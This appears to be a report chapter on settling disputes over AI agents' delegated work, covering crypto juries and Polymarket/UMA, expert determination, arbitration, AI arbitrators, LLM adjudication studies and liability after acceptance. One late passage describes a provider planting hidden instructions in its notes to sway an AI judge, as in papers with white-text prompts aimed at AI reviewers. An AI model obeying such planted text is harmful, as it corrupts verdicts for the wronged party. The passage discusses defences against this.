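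In Schuh's example of the Accord design, a client refuses to pay a freelance developer $2,000, claiming that the developer did not deliver. The dispute goes to three jurors, who have each staked at least 1,000 units of the court's token. Two vote for a refund and one against. The two in the majority each earn $7 and a share of the 200 units that the third juror loses. If nobody appeals within 72 hours, the client gets its money back. The case takes about four days and costs $15.

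That is cheap, but seven dollars buys only 14 minutes of the invoice clerk's time, enough to check seven lines. The jurors could judge a single line well enough, but for a sample of 100 lines they would have to work for far less than a clerk earns or skip most of the evidence.

### When a larger jury makes things worse

An appeal to a larger jury makes bribery more expensive and can make the verdict more accurate. Schuh uses an eighteenth-century result from the Marquis de Condorcet, which assumes that jurors make mistakes independently. If each juror is right 60% of the time, three jurors reach the right verdict 65% of the time and 31 jurors 87% of the time. But if each juror is right only 40% of the time, three jurors reach the right verdict 35% of the time and 31 jurors 13% of the time.

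The 3% discount could easily be a case of the second kind. Most jurors who saw only the documents would wrongly conclude that the client had underpaid, and each appeal would make that verdict more certain. Jurors who read the same incomplete file also tend to make the same errors, so even when most of them are right, extra jurors help less than the formula implies.

Accord lets a court admit only jurors with a particular credential, such as a professional license. This could help with accounting questions but not with the phone call.

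Bribery remains possible even though the votes are secret at first. A juror can give their vote and secret number to a briber, who can check them against the published hash. Two bribed jurors out of three also form the majority, so they keep their stakes unless an appeal reverses their verdict. Schuh advises using such a jury only for disputes worth less than the minimum cost of corrupting it.

### Agreement need not be truth

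*Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, 2022) proves two results about juries whose members care only about their pay and the effort they put in.

One problem with rewarding jurors for voting with the majority is that it is always an equilibrium for nobody to make any effort. In an equilibrium, no juror can do better by changing only their own behavior. Suppose two of three jurors toss a coin. The third has a 75% chance of being in the majority whichever way they vote, so reading the evidence doesn't improve their chances.

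For every equilibrium in which the jury is probably right, there is another in which the jury is as likely to be wrong as the first is to be right. If every juror switches to voting against what the evidence suggests, they still agree with one another as often as before and earn the same, so the two equilibria can't be distinguished by the payments alone.

A prejudice shared by jurors can have the same effect as deliberately voting for the wrong side. Suppose three jurors are each paid only if they vote with the majority. One has read the file carefully and thinks the provider is right, but expects each of the other two to side with the client 80% of the time. That juror has a 96% chance of being paid for voting for the client, but only a 36% chance for voting for the provider.

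In Caragiannis and Schwartzbach's model, jurors can compare their own opinions with verdicts in similar past cases to learn whether to trust their judgment or vote against it. If most jurors are well informed, suitable payments then lead to the right verdict with high probability. This result comes from theory and simulations, not from a test with real jurors. It also suggests that a new court is most fragile in its first cases, when jurors have no verdicts to learn from.

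### UMA's voters and the minerals deal

UMA lets anyone who has staked its token vote, rather than drawing a jury. Votes count in proportion to the stake, and those who vote for the losing answer pay a penalty. The system is meant to resist corruption because buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than the attacker could gain.

A few holders have much of the voting power. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of blockchain prediction markets, reports that five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes. The largest 13 controlled more than 65%, which is enough to pass an answer. Smaller voters may also follow a large one, because they pay a penalty if they vote for the losing side.

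This system failed publicly in March 2025. Polymarket, a betting website, relies on UMA to settle many of its bets. About $7 million was traded on one bet about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues write that it had not, but someone proposed "yes" anyway. Another person challenged that answer, and the voters upheld it. Schuh puts one participant's share of the voting power at about 25%. That is far short of 65%, so other voters must also have voted "yes", either because they were convinced or because they feared the penalty.

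A dispute later that year was about the meaning of the word "suit". People had bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear one before July. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, and people disagreed about whether that counted. The voters decided that it did not. Examining the evidence more carefully would not have settled the dispute, because everyone had seen the photographs.

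*Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reported that in June 2026 a $345 million bet on peace with Iran was stuck because of the word "permanent". In another case, the company Strategy sold bitcoin before a bet's deadline but announced the sale afterward, and the rules did not make clear whether the sale counted. An agent could cause the same argument by finishing the invoices on Friday and delivering the list on Monday, if the deadline falls in between. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported in July on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

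### What the full record shows

Famous disputes are a poor guide to how often a system fails. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs Polymarket's history from blockchain records through November 2025. People proposed 159,447 answers and disputed 1,604 of them, or 1.0%.

In newer versions of Polymarket's software, the first dispute usually cancels the proposed answer and starts a new request, so most of these disputes did not lead straight to a vote. In 253 cases, someone also disputed the answer to a new request. Settling the question then took a median of 2.8 to 3.7 days, depending on the version. A contract for agents could copy this by sending the work back for repair after the first challenge and paying an adjudicator only after the second.

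Some errors may have gone unchallenged, so a dispute rate of 1% doesn't mean that 99% of the answers were right. In the newest version, the first proposed answer matched the final one in 99.9% of settled cases in November 2025, but an answer that nobody challenges automatically becomes the final one. A small group made most of that month's 27,378 proposals, with 45% coming from a single blockchain address. Practiced proposers probably make fewer mistakes than a client and a provider dealing with each other for the first time.

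Many challenges concern timing. Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 UMA voting records from before June 2026. The voters' decisions were:

| Decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 1,792 | 53.9% |
| Yes | 823 | 24.8% |
| No | 640 | 19.3% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2.0% |

"Too early" means nobody should have proposed the answer yet, even if it later turns out to be right. An agent can make the same mistake by reporting a credit note as missing when the supplier is about to send it. If the adjudicator can only pay or refuse, it has to punish one side for what may be only a delay. A contract should let the adjudicator postpone the decision until a fixed date.

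Polymarket also clarifies its rules while bets are open. Nechepurenko matched official clarifications to the requests they affected and found 1,711 pairs. In 1,426 (83%), the clarification came after the request but before anyone proposed an answer. The newer software usually creates the request when it sets up the question, so people may already have placed bets under the earlier wording. The records don't show whether the clarifications changed the outcome of any bet.

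A late clarification can be worse for a provider than for a bettor, because the agent may already have done the work under earlier instructions. Under the contract, every clarification should carry a date and apply only to work the agent has not yet done, unless both sides agree otherwise.

### A second review

Liu and colleagues point out that UMA's vote both decides the dispute and defines the correct answer, so nobody independent can overrule a vote that someone has bought or swayed. They propose adding another layer.

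Most answers would still become final without a challenge. Before a vote on a challenged answer, the system would estimate how much an attacker could gain from a wrong decision, and allow the vote only if voters had staked enough to make an attack unprofitable. If an attacker could gain $10,000 and needed 65% of the vote, the voters together would have to stake at least $10,000/0.65, or about $15,385. The attacker would then need to stake $10,000 to control 65% of the vote, and would lose that stake. A voter can use the same stake for several disputes, so a further rule keeps the system from counting the money twice.

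The vote settles the question at once, but the voters' stakes stay locked for a time (48 hours in the study's simulations). During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the voters were wrong, the original payment stands, but the voters lose their stakes, which are used to compensate the people they harmed. In the invoice job, a provider that wrongly lost its fee would receive compensation from the voters' stakes.

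Voters also need a reason to study the evidence, so the system pays them. Liu and colleagues estimated the cost using 3,029 disputed Polymarket bets, assuming that checking the evidence cost a voter $0.20, $1 or $4 on average. At those costs, total rewards of about $20, $120 and $480 were enough for 99% of the bets they could secure. They set aside 24 bets because the stake required was more than all of UMA's voters had. They estimated that an attacker could have gained more from those bets than it cost to control the vote.

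Disputes over delegated work would often cost more to check. At the wage Liu and colleagues assume, four dollars pays for 20 minutes, but checking 100 invoice lines takes 200 minutes and would cost $40. Because the rewards rise in proportion to the cost of checking, they would have to be ten times as high for a dispute with the same amount at stake.

The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions: every question has a definite answer, voters study the evidence before they vote, someone appeals every corrupt decision, and the reviewer never makes a mistake. Under those conditions, attacking the minerals vote would have been unprofitable. The suit question would still have been a problem because it was ambiguous, and Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous questions from their model. They recommend clearer wording, named sources and rules for unusual cases before anyone votes.

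### From bets to invoices

A bet on a public event suits a jury better than a delegated job does, partly because its evidence is public. Anyone can read the news about a minerals deal, but the invoices and bank records from the wholesaler's job are private. Accord keeps outsiders from reading the evidence by encrypting it separately for each juror, but three strangers on the jury would still see the bank records. The operator that handles the encryption could also leak the evidence.

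Many people also watch a popular bet, and everyone who stands to lose from a wrong answer has a reason to challenge it. In November 2025, 39 addresses brought the 64 disputes in the newest version of Polymarket's software. In the invoice job, usually only the client will check the result. A low dispute rate there could mean that the agent does good work or that the client is too busy to check, so Polymarket's 1% dispute rate is not a forecast for agents' work.

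Most bets have a yes-or-no answer, while a list of 600 errors can be mostly right. The parties can turn the list into a yes-or-no question by asking whether more than ten of 100 sampled lines are false alarms. Language models might do some of the reading, which *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) explores using UMA's disputes. A jury of strangers could decide from clear documents whether the client paid an invoice twice, but not whether a supplier agreed to a discount by phone.

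## Experts, arbitrators and AI adjudicators

A jury that sees only the documents cannot find out whether a supplier agreed to a 3% discount by phone, but an accountant could call the supplier and ask. There are three established ways to put such a person in charge of a dispute.

In expert determination, the parties hire a specialist to answer a defined question, such as how many of 100 sampled invoice lines are false alarms. In arbitration, they hand the dispute to one or more private judges, who hear both sides and issue an award. In interim adjudication, which the building industry uses, someone makes a quick decision that both sides must obey until a court or an arbitrator decides otherwise. In England, the three compare roughly as follows:

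| | Expert determination | Arbitration | Interim adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A specialist, such as an accountant | One or three arbitrators, often lawyers or people from the trade | Usually a surveyor, an engineer or a lawyer |
| On what material | Whatever the contract allows, including the expert's own knowledge | The evidence and arguments of both sides | Mostly documents, plus whatever the adjudicator asks for |
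| Reasons | Only if the contract requires them | Normally required | Usually if a party asks |
| How the loser can attack it | By showing fraud, or that the expert did not follow the instructions | By showing a lack of authority or serious unfairness, and occasionally an error of law | On similar grounds, or by having the whole dispute decided again |
| How the winner enforces it | By suing for breach of contract | Through the courts, at home or abroad | Through a fast court procedure |

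An expert can rely on personal experience. Doug Jones' *Expert Determination* (2023) quotes an old description of a valuer, who may decide "solely by the use of his eyes, his knowledge and his skill". An expert who has worked in wholesale would recognize a bill split in half. An arbitrator who knew about this practice would normally have to raise it with both sides before relying on it.

When the parties are in different countries, arbitration has the advantage that its awards are easier to enforce abroad. Under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with more than 170 member countries, courts must enforce a foreign award unless one of a few exceptions applies. Article V(1)(d) makes an exception for an arbitration that did not follow the agreed procedure, but there is none for a mistake about the facts. The convention generally doesn't cover an expert's answer or an interim decision, so a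 client in Ohio might have to sue a provider in Poland to enforce one. Escrow avoids much of this difficulty because the escrow holder can release the money as soon as the expert signs.

### An expert's mistakes usually stand

*Jones v Sherwood Computer Services Limited plc*, an English case reported in 1992, concerned the sale of a company. The two sides' accountants could not agree on the amount of certain sales, so they referred the question to an independent firm. According to Estates Gazette's *Jones and others v Sherwood Computer Services plc*, the firm certified the figure the buyer's accountants considered correct, without giving reasons. The sellers said the figure was wrong, but the Court of Appeal held that they were bound by it.

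Lord Justice Dillon first asked what the parties had told the expert to decide, and then what kind of mistake the expert had allegedly made. An expert who values shares in the wrong company has not done the job, so the valuation is not binding. If the expert values the right shares badly, both sides have to accept the result. Dillon relied on an earlier judgment by Lord Denning, who said of parties who agree on a valuer, "Even if he has made a mistake they are still bound by it." The Court of Appeal also quoted that sentence in *Barclays Bank Plc v Nylon Capital LLP* (2011).

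A later building dispute had a similar outcome. Building's *Don't use an independent expert to resolve a dispute* recounts that a contractor, Owen Pell, left a site before finishing an extension for a firm called Bindi, and an expert decided Bindi should pay 80% of the final bill. Bindi refused, claiming the expert was biased and had made gross errors. CMS's *Owen Pell Limited v Bindi (London) Limited* reports that the court would not read an exception for gross errors into the agreement, because that would have defeated the purpose of a final decision.

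Suppose the expert in the invoice job counts 11 false alarms in the sample, one over the limit, and the provider can show that one of them was a real invoice error. The provider would still lose its fee. Many contracts soften this rule by making the expert's answer final except for "manifest error", which English courts read narrowly as a mistake so obvious that nobody could reasonably dispute it. An addition mistake would probably qualify, but a misjudged discount probably would not.

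The parties in *Jones* were given no reasons, so nobody could repeat the accountants' work. An expert's answer can therefore be final even when nobody can test whether it is wrong. A client and provider can avoid this by requiring the expert to give them the verdict on each line, which adds little work because the expert has to write those verdicts down anyway.

The parties should also define the expert's question carefully. In the *Barclays* case, the contract let an accountant decide whether a dispute fell within the accountant's own remit. The Court of Appeal held that a court makes the final decision on that question, whatever the contract provides. Judges read arbitration clauses broadly because they assume that businesses want one tribunal to decide all their disputes, but they don't assume this about expert clauses. If the invoice contract refers only the count of false alarms to an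 expert, an argument about missing bank records will probably end up in court.

### The agreed test and no other

An expert who doesn't use the method the contract requires can lose the protection of *Jones*, even if the method used is better. In *Veba Oil Supply and Trading Gmbh v Petrotrade Inc* (2001), a buyer had ordered 25,000 tonnes of gasoil with a maximum density of 0.876 kilograms per liter, measured by the D1298 test. The contract also made the independent inspector's finding binding except for fraud or manifest error.

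The inspectors in Antwerp used another test, D4052, and measured 0.8750, just inside the limit. Steamship Mutual's *Cargo Quality* (2010) reports that both sides agreed that D4052 was more accurate and was the usual test in Antwerp, and that the oil would also have passed D1298. The Court of Appeal still held that the finding was not binding. If an expert departs from the instructions, the finding does not bind the parties even if the result would have been the same, unless the departure is so trivial that it could not possibly matter to either side.

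A buyer can have a good reason for wanting a particular test, for example because its own customers use it, so the decision is less pedantic than it may look. A court took the same approach in *Shell UK Ltd et al v Enterprise Oil plc*, a 1999 case about how to divide an oil field between its owners. The expert had mapped the seabed with a different computer package from the one the contract specified. The judge considered this a material departure, even though the two packages were almost equivalent.

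These cases are a warning for anyone who names an AI model as an adjudicator. If the contract specifies version 5 of a model and a particular prompt, and the company running the model switches to version 6, the loser could argue that nobody carried out the agreed test. Proving that version 6 is more accurate might not help the winner. Since companies often withdraw old models, the contract should specify what replaces the named version and who has to approve the change.

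### How commodity traders settle quality

Oil and grain traders have long had to settle disputes about cargoes already at sea. One solution is to treat the inspection certificate issued at loading as final. The seller then knows it will be paid, but the buyer bears the risk of a bad sample.

In *Septo Trading Inc. v Tintrade Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered a dispute over about 41,000 tonnes of fuel oil loaded in Latvia in 2018. The contract allowed no more than 0.1% sediment. An inspector took samples from the tanks on shore and certified 0.04%. A sample taken near Gibraltar ten days after loading showed 0.37%. Most of the shore samples had met the limit, but the tanks held incompatible oils, which produced the sediment when they were mixed on board.

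The main contract made the certificate binding, while a set of standard terms made it binding only for the invoice and let the buyer claim later. The trial judge applied both and awarded the buyer $3,058,801. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, so the buyer was bound by the certificate.

Accepting the invoices month by month carries a similar risk, so a final certificate should be based on a test of the whole job. The standard terms in *Septo* also contain a compromise worth copying, in which the buyer pays on the certificate and then has 45 days after unloading to claim over quality.

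The other solution is to keep samples and let people from the trade judge them. GAFTA, a trade association for grain and animal feed, and FOSFA, its counterpart for oilseeds and fats, run such arbitrations. Under the GAFTA rules in *R G Grain Trade Llp (UK) v Feed Factors International Ltd*, the parties seal one sample for laboratory analysis and another for arbitration. For most quality claims, GAFTA gives buyers 21 days from the end of unloading to begin arbitration. The arbitrators have worked in the trade, and lawyers traditionally attend the hearing only if both sides agree. A panel still usually costs thousands of pounds.

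On the day of delivery, a client and a provider can seal a sample for free by recording a hash of the invoices, the client's list of discounts and the finished work.

### Pay now, argue later

Builders used to wait years for disputed payments, and some went bankrupt in the meantime. Since 1998, under a 1996 act, either party to most UK construction contracts has been able to ask for adjudication at any time. The aim is to get the dispute to an adjudicator within seven days of the request. The adjudicator then has 28 days to decide, up to 42 if the party that brought the dispute agrees, or longer if both parties agree.

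The loser of an adjudication has to pay promptly, even if it plans to go to court. Judges will enforce a decision that contains mistakes if the adjudicator answered the right question and treated both sides fairly. But a client who pays and later wins in court may find that the builder has no money left. An AI provider could also go out of business before its client gets the money back.

Adjudication is cheap by legal standards. The UK's Construction Industry Council introduced a procedure for small disputes in 2020, with a fee of £2,000 for claims of up to £10,000. Each side also pays for its own preparation. For the invoice job, that would still be more than a fifth of the amount in dispute.

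An expert with a narrower task would cost less. Checking 100 lines takes 200 minutes, so an accountant who charges 150 dollars an hour would cost 500 dollars. If one job in 20 went to the accountant, the average cost would be 25 dollars a job. The contract could give the accountant five working days to answer, have the escrow pay out the next day, and require the losing party to pay the accountant's bill.

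None of this works for a single 99-cent job, because five minutes of the accountant's time costs $12.50. As with bonded challenges, the parties would have to group such jobs into one dispute. Arbitration makes more sense for a large claim, or when the winner may have to collect money in another country.

### A fingerprint of the terms

Before an adjudicator can decide anything, the parties have to establish what they agreed. This is harder when two agents made the deal in a second and no person read the terms. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private arbitrations, and Integra Ledger, a technology company, published an open standard for this in June 2026. It works as follows, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*:

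1. The provider publishes its terms as a file and quotes the file's hash, or fingerprint.
2. The client's agent downloads the file, computes the hash itself and compares the two.
3. If they match and the terms are acceptable, the agent pays. The payment record includes the hash, and each side keeps a copy of the file.
4. In a dispute, either side can compute the hash of its copy again and compare it with the one in the payment record.

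Suppose the client's copy of the invoice contract allows 10 false alarms and the provider's copy allows 30. Only one copy can match the recorded hash, so checking both against it settles the dispute in seconds. But the hash doesn't contain the terms, and nobody can recover them from it if both sides lose the file.

The record also contains no information about the work, because the hash is the same whether the agent delivers a perfect list or an empty one. Hashing doesn't clarify vague terms either, since a contract that asks for "useful notes" can be hashed just as well as one that limits false alarms to ten in 100. To settle more disputes with the hash, the parties should put the acceptance criteria, the sampling program and the client's list of discounts in the same file as the terms.

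Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only a web address where the terms can be found. The hash is optional, so providers can follow the standard without offering even that much proof. They can also name a method for resolving disputes, a jurisdiction and a contact. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* describes resolving disputes after a failure as uneconomic for large numbers of cheap transactions, and suggests checking the work before or around the time of payment.

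The American Arbitration Association (AAA) could gain business from the standard if more contracts named it to handle disputes. But the standard is free, and a provider can name any adjudicator. In July 2026 the AAA also announced a panel for disputes over smart contracts and digital assets (*AAA Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes*, 2026).

### The AAA's AI arbitrator

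Since November 2025, the AAA has also offered an AI system that drafts awards in two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. Both parties must agree to use it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, and describes it as the first tool from a major arbitration institution to generate awards.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a procedure in which each side submits its arguments and documents, and an AI summarizes them. The parties correct the summaries. The AI then analyzes the main issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit the analysis and send comments back. Finally, the AI drafts an award, which the human reviews, changes if necessary and issues.

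The parties never see the AI's analysis of the main issues or its draft award, so they cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed. The arbitrator may find it easier to approve a finished draft than to think the case through again. The AAA could address this concern by publishing how often its arbitrators reverse the AI's proposed outcome.

The AAA reports that disputes ended 20–25% sooner and cost at least 35% less in early results from its AI arbitrator. But as of March 2026, the system had not issued its first award, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The article, published that May, already mentions savings of this size, so they can hardly come from a long record of real cases. The start has been slow partly because both sides must consent. *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) reported that many lawyers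 were reluctant to go first.

For now the service covers only construction. Even if the AAA extended it to jobs like the invoice one, a procedure based on documents would miss the phone call unless the purchasing manager or the supplier wrote a statement about it.

### Agreeing with the voters

There is more evidence about how well models decide disputed bets. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026), Junhao Wen, Juncen Zhou and Junjie Huang gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket questions already settled through UMA, whose token holders vote on disputes. The researchers let the models search the web but told them to use only information from before each decision. Each model answered every question three times, and its majority answer counted.

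| Model | Agreed with UMA's outcome | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

A model that answers consistently is not necessarily right. GPT-4o Search Preview repeated its answers more often than GPT-4o did but agreed with UMA less often.

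A model can also agree with UMA and be wrong, because the voters sometimes make mistakes. A model that correctly answered "no" to the bet on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States would have disagreed with UMA's "yes". Suppose the voters are right in 95% of disputes over yes-or-no questions. A model that agrees with them 89.6% of the time could then be right in anywhere from 84.6% of cases, if it shares all their mistakes, to 94.6%, if it shares none.

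Articles that revealed the outcome may also have helped the models. Wen and colleagues asked them to ignore later information, but a search could still have returned such an article.

In a second test, four models read the rules of 549 disputed questions and 549 undisputed ones, and predicted which would be disputed. Guessing would be right half the time. The models were right 40% to 57% of the time, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, identified only 34% of the disputed questions. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes depend mainly on later events and conflicting reports. A client can still ask a model to look for vague wording in a contract, but finding none is not a sign that there will be no dispute.

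### Three models and the same mistake

A contract could reduce the risk of error by asking several models that make different mistakes. Tarun Kota tested this in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* with 1,189 questions from Kalshi, another betting market. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta received the same search results and answered yes or no.

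Individually, the models were right 81–82% of the time. A majority vote raised this to 82.9%, and giving more weight to confident answers raised it to 83.4%. If the models had made mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

All three models often misread the evidence in the same way. One question was whether a budget law would cut at least 800 billion dollars from Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes. The sources put the cuts in one version of the bill at about 625 billion and suggested that another version would add more than 200 billion. All three models identified these figures but wrongly answered "no" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. Three models judging the invoices could make the same mistake with the phone discount.

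Kota also had the models read one another's reasoning and answer again. This version was right only 76.1% of the time. He attributes the drop to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but his figures make that doubtful. After reading the others' reasoning, the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two correct answers. Most of the drop must therefore have come before the discussion, perhaps because the two versions used different prompts.

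Parties can use disagreement between models to decide when to call in a person. When all three models agreed, they were right 88% of the time, compared with 58% when they split two to one. On the 47% of questions where they agreed with high average confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. If the same held for 100 disputed invoice lines, the models could settle 47 of them with about one mistake, and the accountant would check the other 53 for about $265, instead of all 100 for $500. But Kota chose the confidence threshold using the same questions he tested it on, and questions about public events may be easier than invoices, so the parties should try the method on old invoices first.

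### A judge that thinks like the worker

Shared mistakes matter even more when one model judges another's work. In Kota's data, when DeepSeek was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. As a judge of DeepSeek's work, Llama would therefore have approved 77 of every 100 wrong answers, while a judge that made mistakes just as often, but independently, would have approved about 19. The two models came from different companies, so a judge built on the same model as the worker might do even worse.

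The contract should therefore name a judge from a different developer, and the parties should test it on cases that the worker's model gets wrong. Information that the agent never had, such as the supplier's answer about the phone call, also helps the judge.

The order of the evidence can influence a model too. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. It gave the same verdict in both orders only about 65% of the time. Newer models may do better, but swapping the order takes only one extra run, so it is practical in every dispute. If the verdict changes when the provider's case is presented before the client's instead of after it, a person should decide.

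A provider might also hide instructions for the judge in its notes, as it might for an AI evaluator in an escrow. In 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 academic papers with hidden instructions, some in white text, asking AI reviewers for a favorable review. The parties can make this harder by giving the judge only the disputed lines, the original documents and the criteria.

A provider that uses hidden instructions could also lose the protection of a final decision. In the judgment that Dillon relied on, Denning made an exception for dishonesty: "Fraud or collusion unravels everything." A contract can avoid argument about whether this exception covers a deceived model by stating that a provider forfeits its fee if it uses hidden instructions.

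### When a person has to decide

In April 2026, a court in Quebec annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. An association of care providers, ARIHQ, had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the province's health authority on behalf of one provider. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because notice of the dispute came too late. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the award cited five sources that did not exist (three court cases, an academic article and an earlier award) and a real decision that did not support the point it was cited for.

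The court held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2026) traces this to an old principle that whoever decides a case must hear it. The award relied centrally on invented sources that the arbitrator had not checked, so the court treated this as a serious breach of procedure and ordered the parties to choose another arbitrator.

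The ruling does not forbid arbitrators to use AI. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the court might have upheld the award if the arbitrator had checked the sources or the errors had been minor. It also notes that the Quebec rule closely resembles Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention, so a court elsewhere might refuse to enforce a similar award. The AAA's procedure is safer because both sides agree to the AI and a human reviews its work, but an award would be open to the same objection if the arbitrator signed the draft without reading it.

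Other laws limit decisions by AI alone. French law allows only a human to act as arbitrator in a domestic case. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can usually object to a fully automated decision about them that has legal or similarly serious effects. That rule protects individuals, so a self-employed bookkeeper might be able to use it, but a wholesaler that trades as a company could not.

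A client and a provider who want a quick verdict from a model can call the process expert determination instead of arbitration. They would then give up enforcement under the New York Convention, and it is unclear whether a court would consider a model's decision as final as an accountant's. It is safer to let the model decide first and give either side three working days to request a human expert, with the loser paying the expert's fee.

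## Who pays when the decision was wrong or the harm appears later

Suppose the invoice job passes its tests, the client accepts it, and the escrow pays the provider 10,000 dollars. Eight months later, a bookkeeper discovers that the client had paid one supplier's 60,000-dollar invoice twice. The agent missed the duplicate, and the supplier has since gone bankrupt, so the client cannot recover the second payment.

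The client might first blame whoever approved the work. English law lets a party sue an expert for negligence, while arbitrators are immune unless they acted in bad faith. But an accountant who earned 500 dollars for checking 100 lines has probably capped any liability at a similar sum, and may have judged all of them correctly, so the client will have to turn to the provider.

### What acceptance ends

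Section 2-607 of the Uniform Commercial Code sets out the usual US rule for goods. Under New York's version, *Effect of Acceptance; Notice of Breach; Burden of Establishing Breach After Acceptance* (New York State Senate, 2014), a buyer that accepts goods must pay the contract price and can no longer reject them. The buyer can still claim compensation for a defect but must prove the breach. It must also notify the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered or should have discovered the defect, or it loses every remedy.

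The New York State Senate's *Revocation of Acceptance in Whole or in Part* (2014), section 2-608 of the same code, lets a buyer take back its acceptance if a defect substantially reduces the value of the goods to the buyer. When it accepted the goods, the buyer must also have either reasonably expected the seller to fix the defect, or not known about it because it was hard to find or because the seller's assurances misled the buyer. A buyer that revokes in time has the same rights as one that rejected the goods at the start.

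One missed payment would probably not be enough, because a list that recovered 300,000 dollars from other suppliers is still valuable. The client would have a better case if it learned that the agent had never opened a third of the files, especially if the provider had assured it that the agent compared every invoice. Both sections cover goods, so a court might not apply them to an agent's work, but a contract can adopt them.

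The US government gives up more when it accepts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs its purchasing, and the standard FAR clause *Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996) makes acceptance conclusive except for latent defects, fraud and "gross mistakes amounting to fraud". If an exception applies, the government can require the contractor to correct or replace the goods for free, or to repay a fair part of the price. The clause also forbids a contractor to resubmit rejected goods without disclosing the earlier rejection, which would be a useful rule for an agent that gets a second attempt. The effect of acceptance is less clear for services, because the FAR rules for orders under the government's pre-negotiated supply contracts make acceptance conclusive for supplies but mention only a right to inspect services.

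### Hidden errors and permitted ones

In federal contracts, a latent defect is one that existed at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection could not have discovered. It is debatable whether the missed 60,000 dollars qualifies. Anyone who looked at that invoice and its two payments would have seen the error in a minute or two, but checking every line would have cost four times the fee. A sample of 300 lines seems a reasonable inspection for a job of this size, so an error outside the sample should count as latent. The parties can avoid the argument by stating in the contract that errors outside the sample are latent.

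The client has a more basic problem, which is that the error may not be a breach. The provider promised that a sample of 300 lines would contain at most three wrong ones, and the sample passed. The parties regarded an error rate of 0.5%, or 200 wrong lines in 40,000, as good work. Even if 800 lines turn out to be wrong, the provider has arguably kept its promise, since work with that many errors passes the test about 15% of the time.

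A client that wants protection against individual errors therefore needs a warranty, a promise about the work that continues after acceptance. The provider might promise to correct any wrong line the client reports within a year, and to compensate the client for any double payment over 5,000 dollars that the provider missed and the client can no longer recover. If the provider expects one such loss in every 100 jobs, averaging 60,000 dollars, the warranty costs it an average of 600 dollars a job. A client could decide whether the warranty is worth a 6% higher price.

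### The fee, the further loss and the outsiders

A failed job can cause three kinds of loss, and the law treats them differently:

| Loss | Example | Usual way to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| The price of the failed job | The 10,000-dollar fee | A refund, a price reduction or a free rerun under the contract |
| The client's further loss | The 60,000 dollars that the client can no longer reclaim | Damages under the contract, unless it excludes them |
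| Harm to outsiders | A supplier cannot pay its staff because the client wrongly withheld 200,000 dollars | The supplier claims against the client, which may then claim against the provider |

Escrow and bonds deal mainly with the first loss, which is often the smallest. For the second, the client has to show that the agent's error caused the loss, which would require evidence that the supplier could still have repaid the money when the agent delivered its list. If the supplier was already bankrupt by then, the error did not cause this loss.

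The loss must also be one that the parties could have foreseen. This rule comes from *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A mill sent its broken crankshaft away as a pattern for a new one, and the carrier delivered it late. The mill stood idle, but the court refused to award its lost profits because the carrier did not know that the mill had no spare. Unrecovered double payments are clearly foreseeable in a job meant to find them. But if the client loses a bank loan because the agent's list made its accounts look worse than they were, the provider may owe nothing for that loss unless it knew about the loan.

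Many contracts bar or limit recovery of the second loss anyway. Software companies commonly exclude lost profits and cap their liability at what the client has paid them. The Uniform Commercial Code generally allows businesses to do this, unless the exclusion is unconscionable. With a cap equal to the fee, the client would recover at most $10,000 of the $60,000.

A cap in the contract does not bind outsiders, since they never agreed to it. The supplier in the table would sue the client for the 200,000 dollars, and the client could not defend itself by showing that an agent had advised it not to pay. Under Section 2-607, a buyer sued over something its seller is responsible for can notify the seller in writing and invite it to join the defense. If the notice warns of the consequences and the seller stays away, the court's findings of fact also bind the seller when the buyer claims against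 it. An agent contract could copy this procedure, so that the client does not have to argue in one court that the invoice was wrong and in another that it was right.

### Whose act it was

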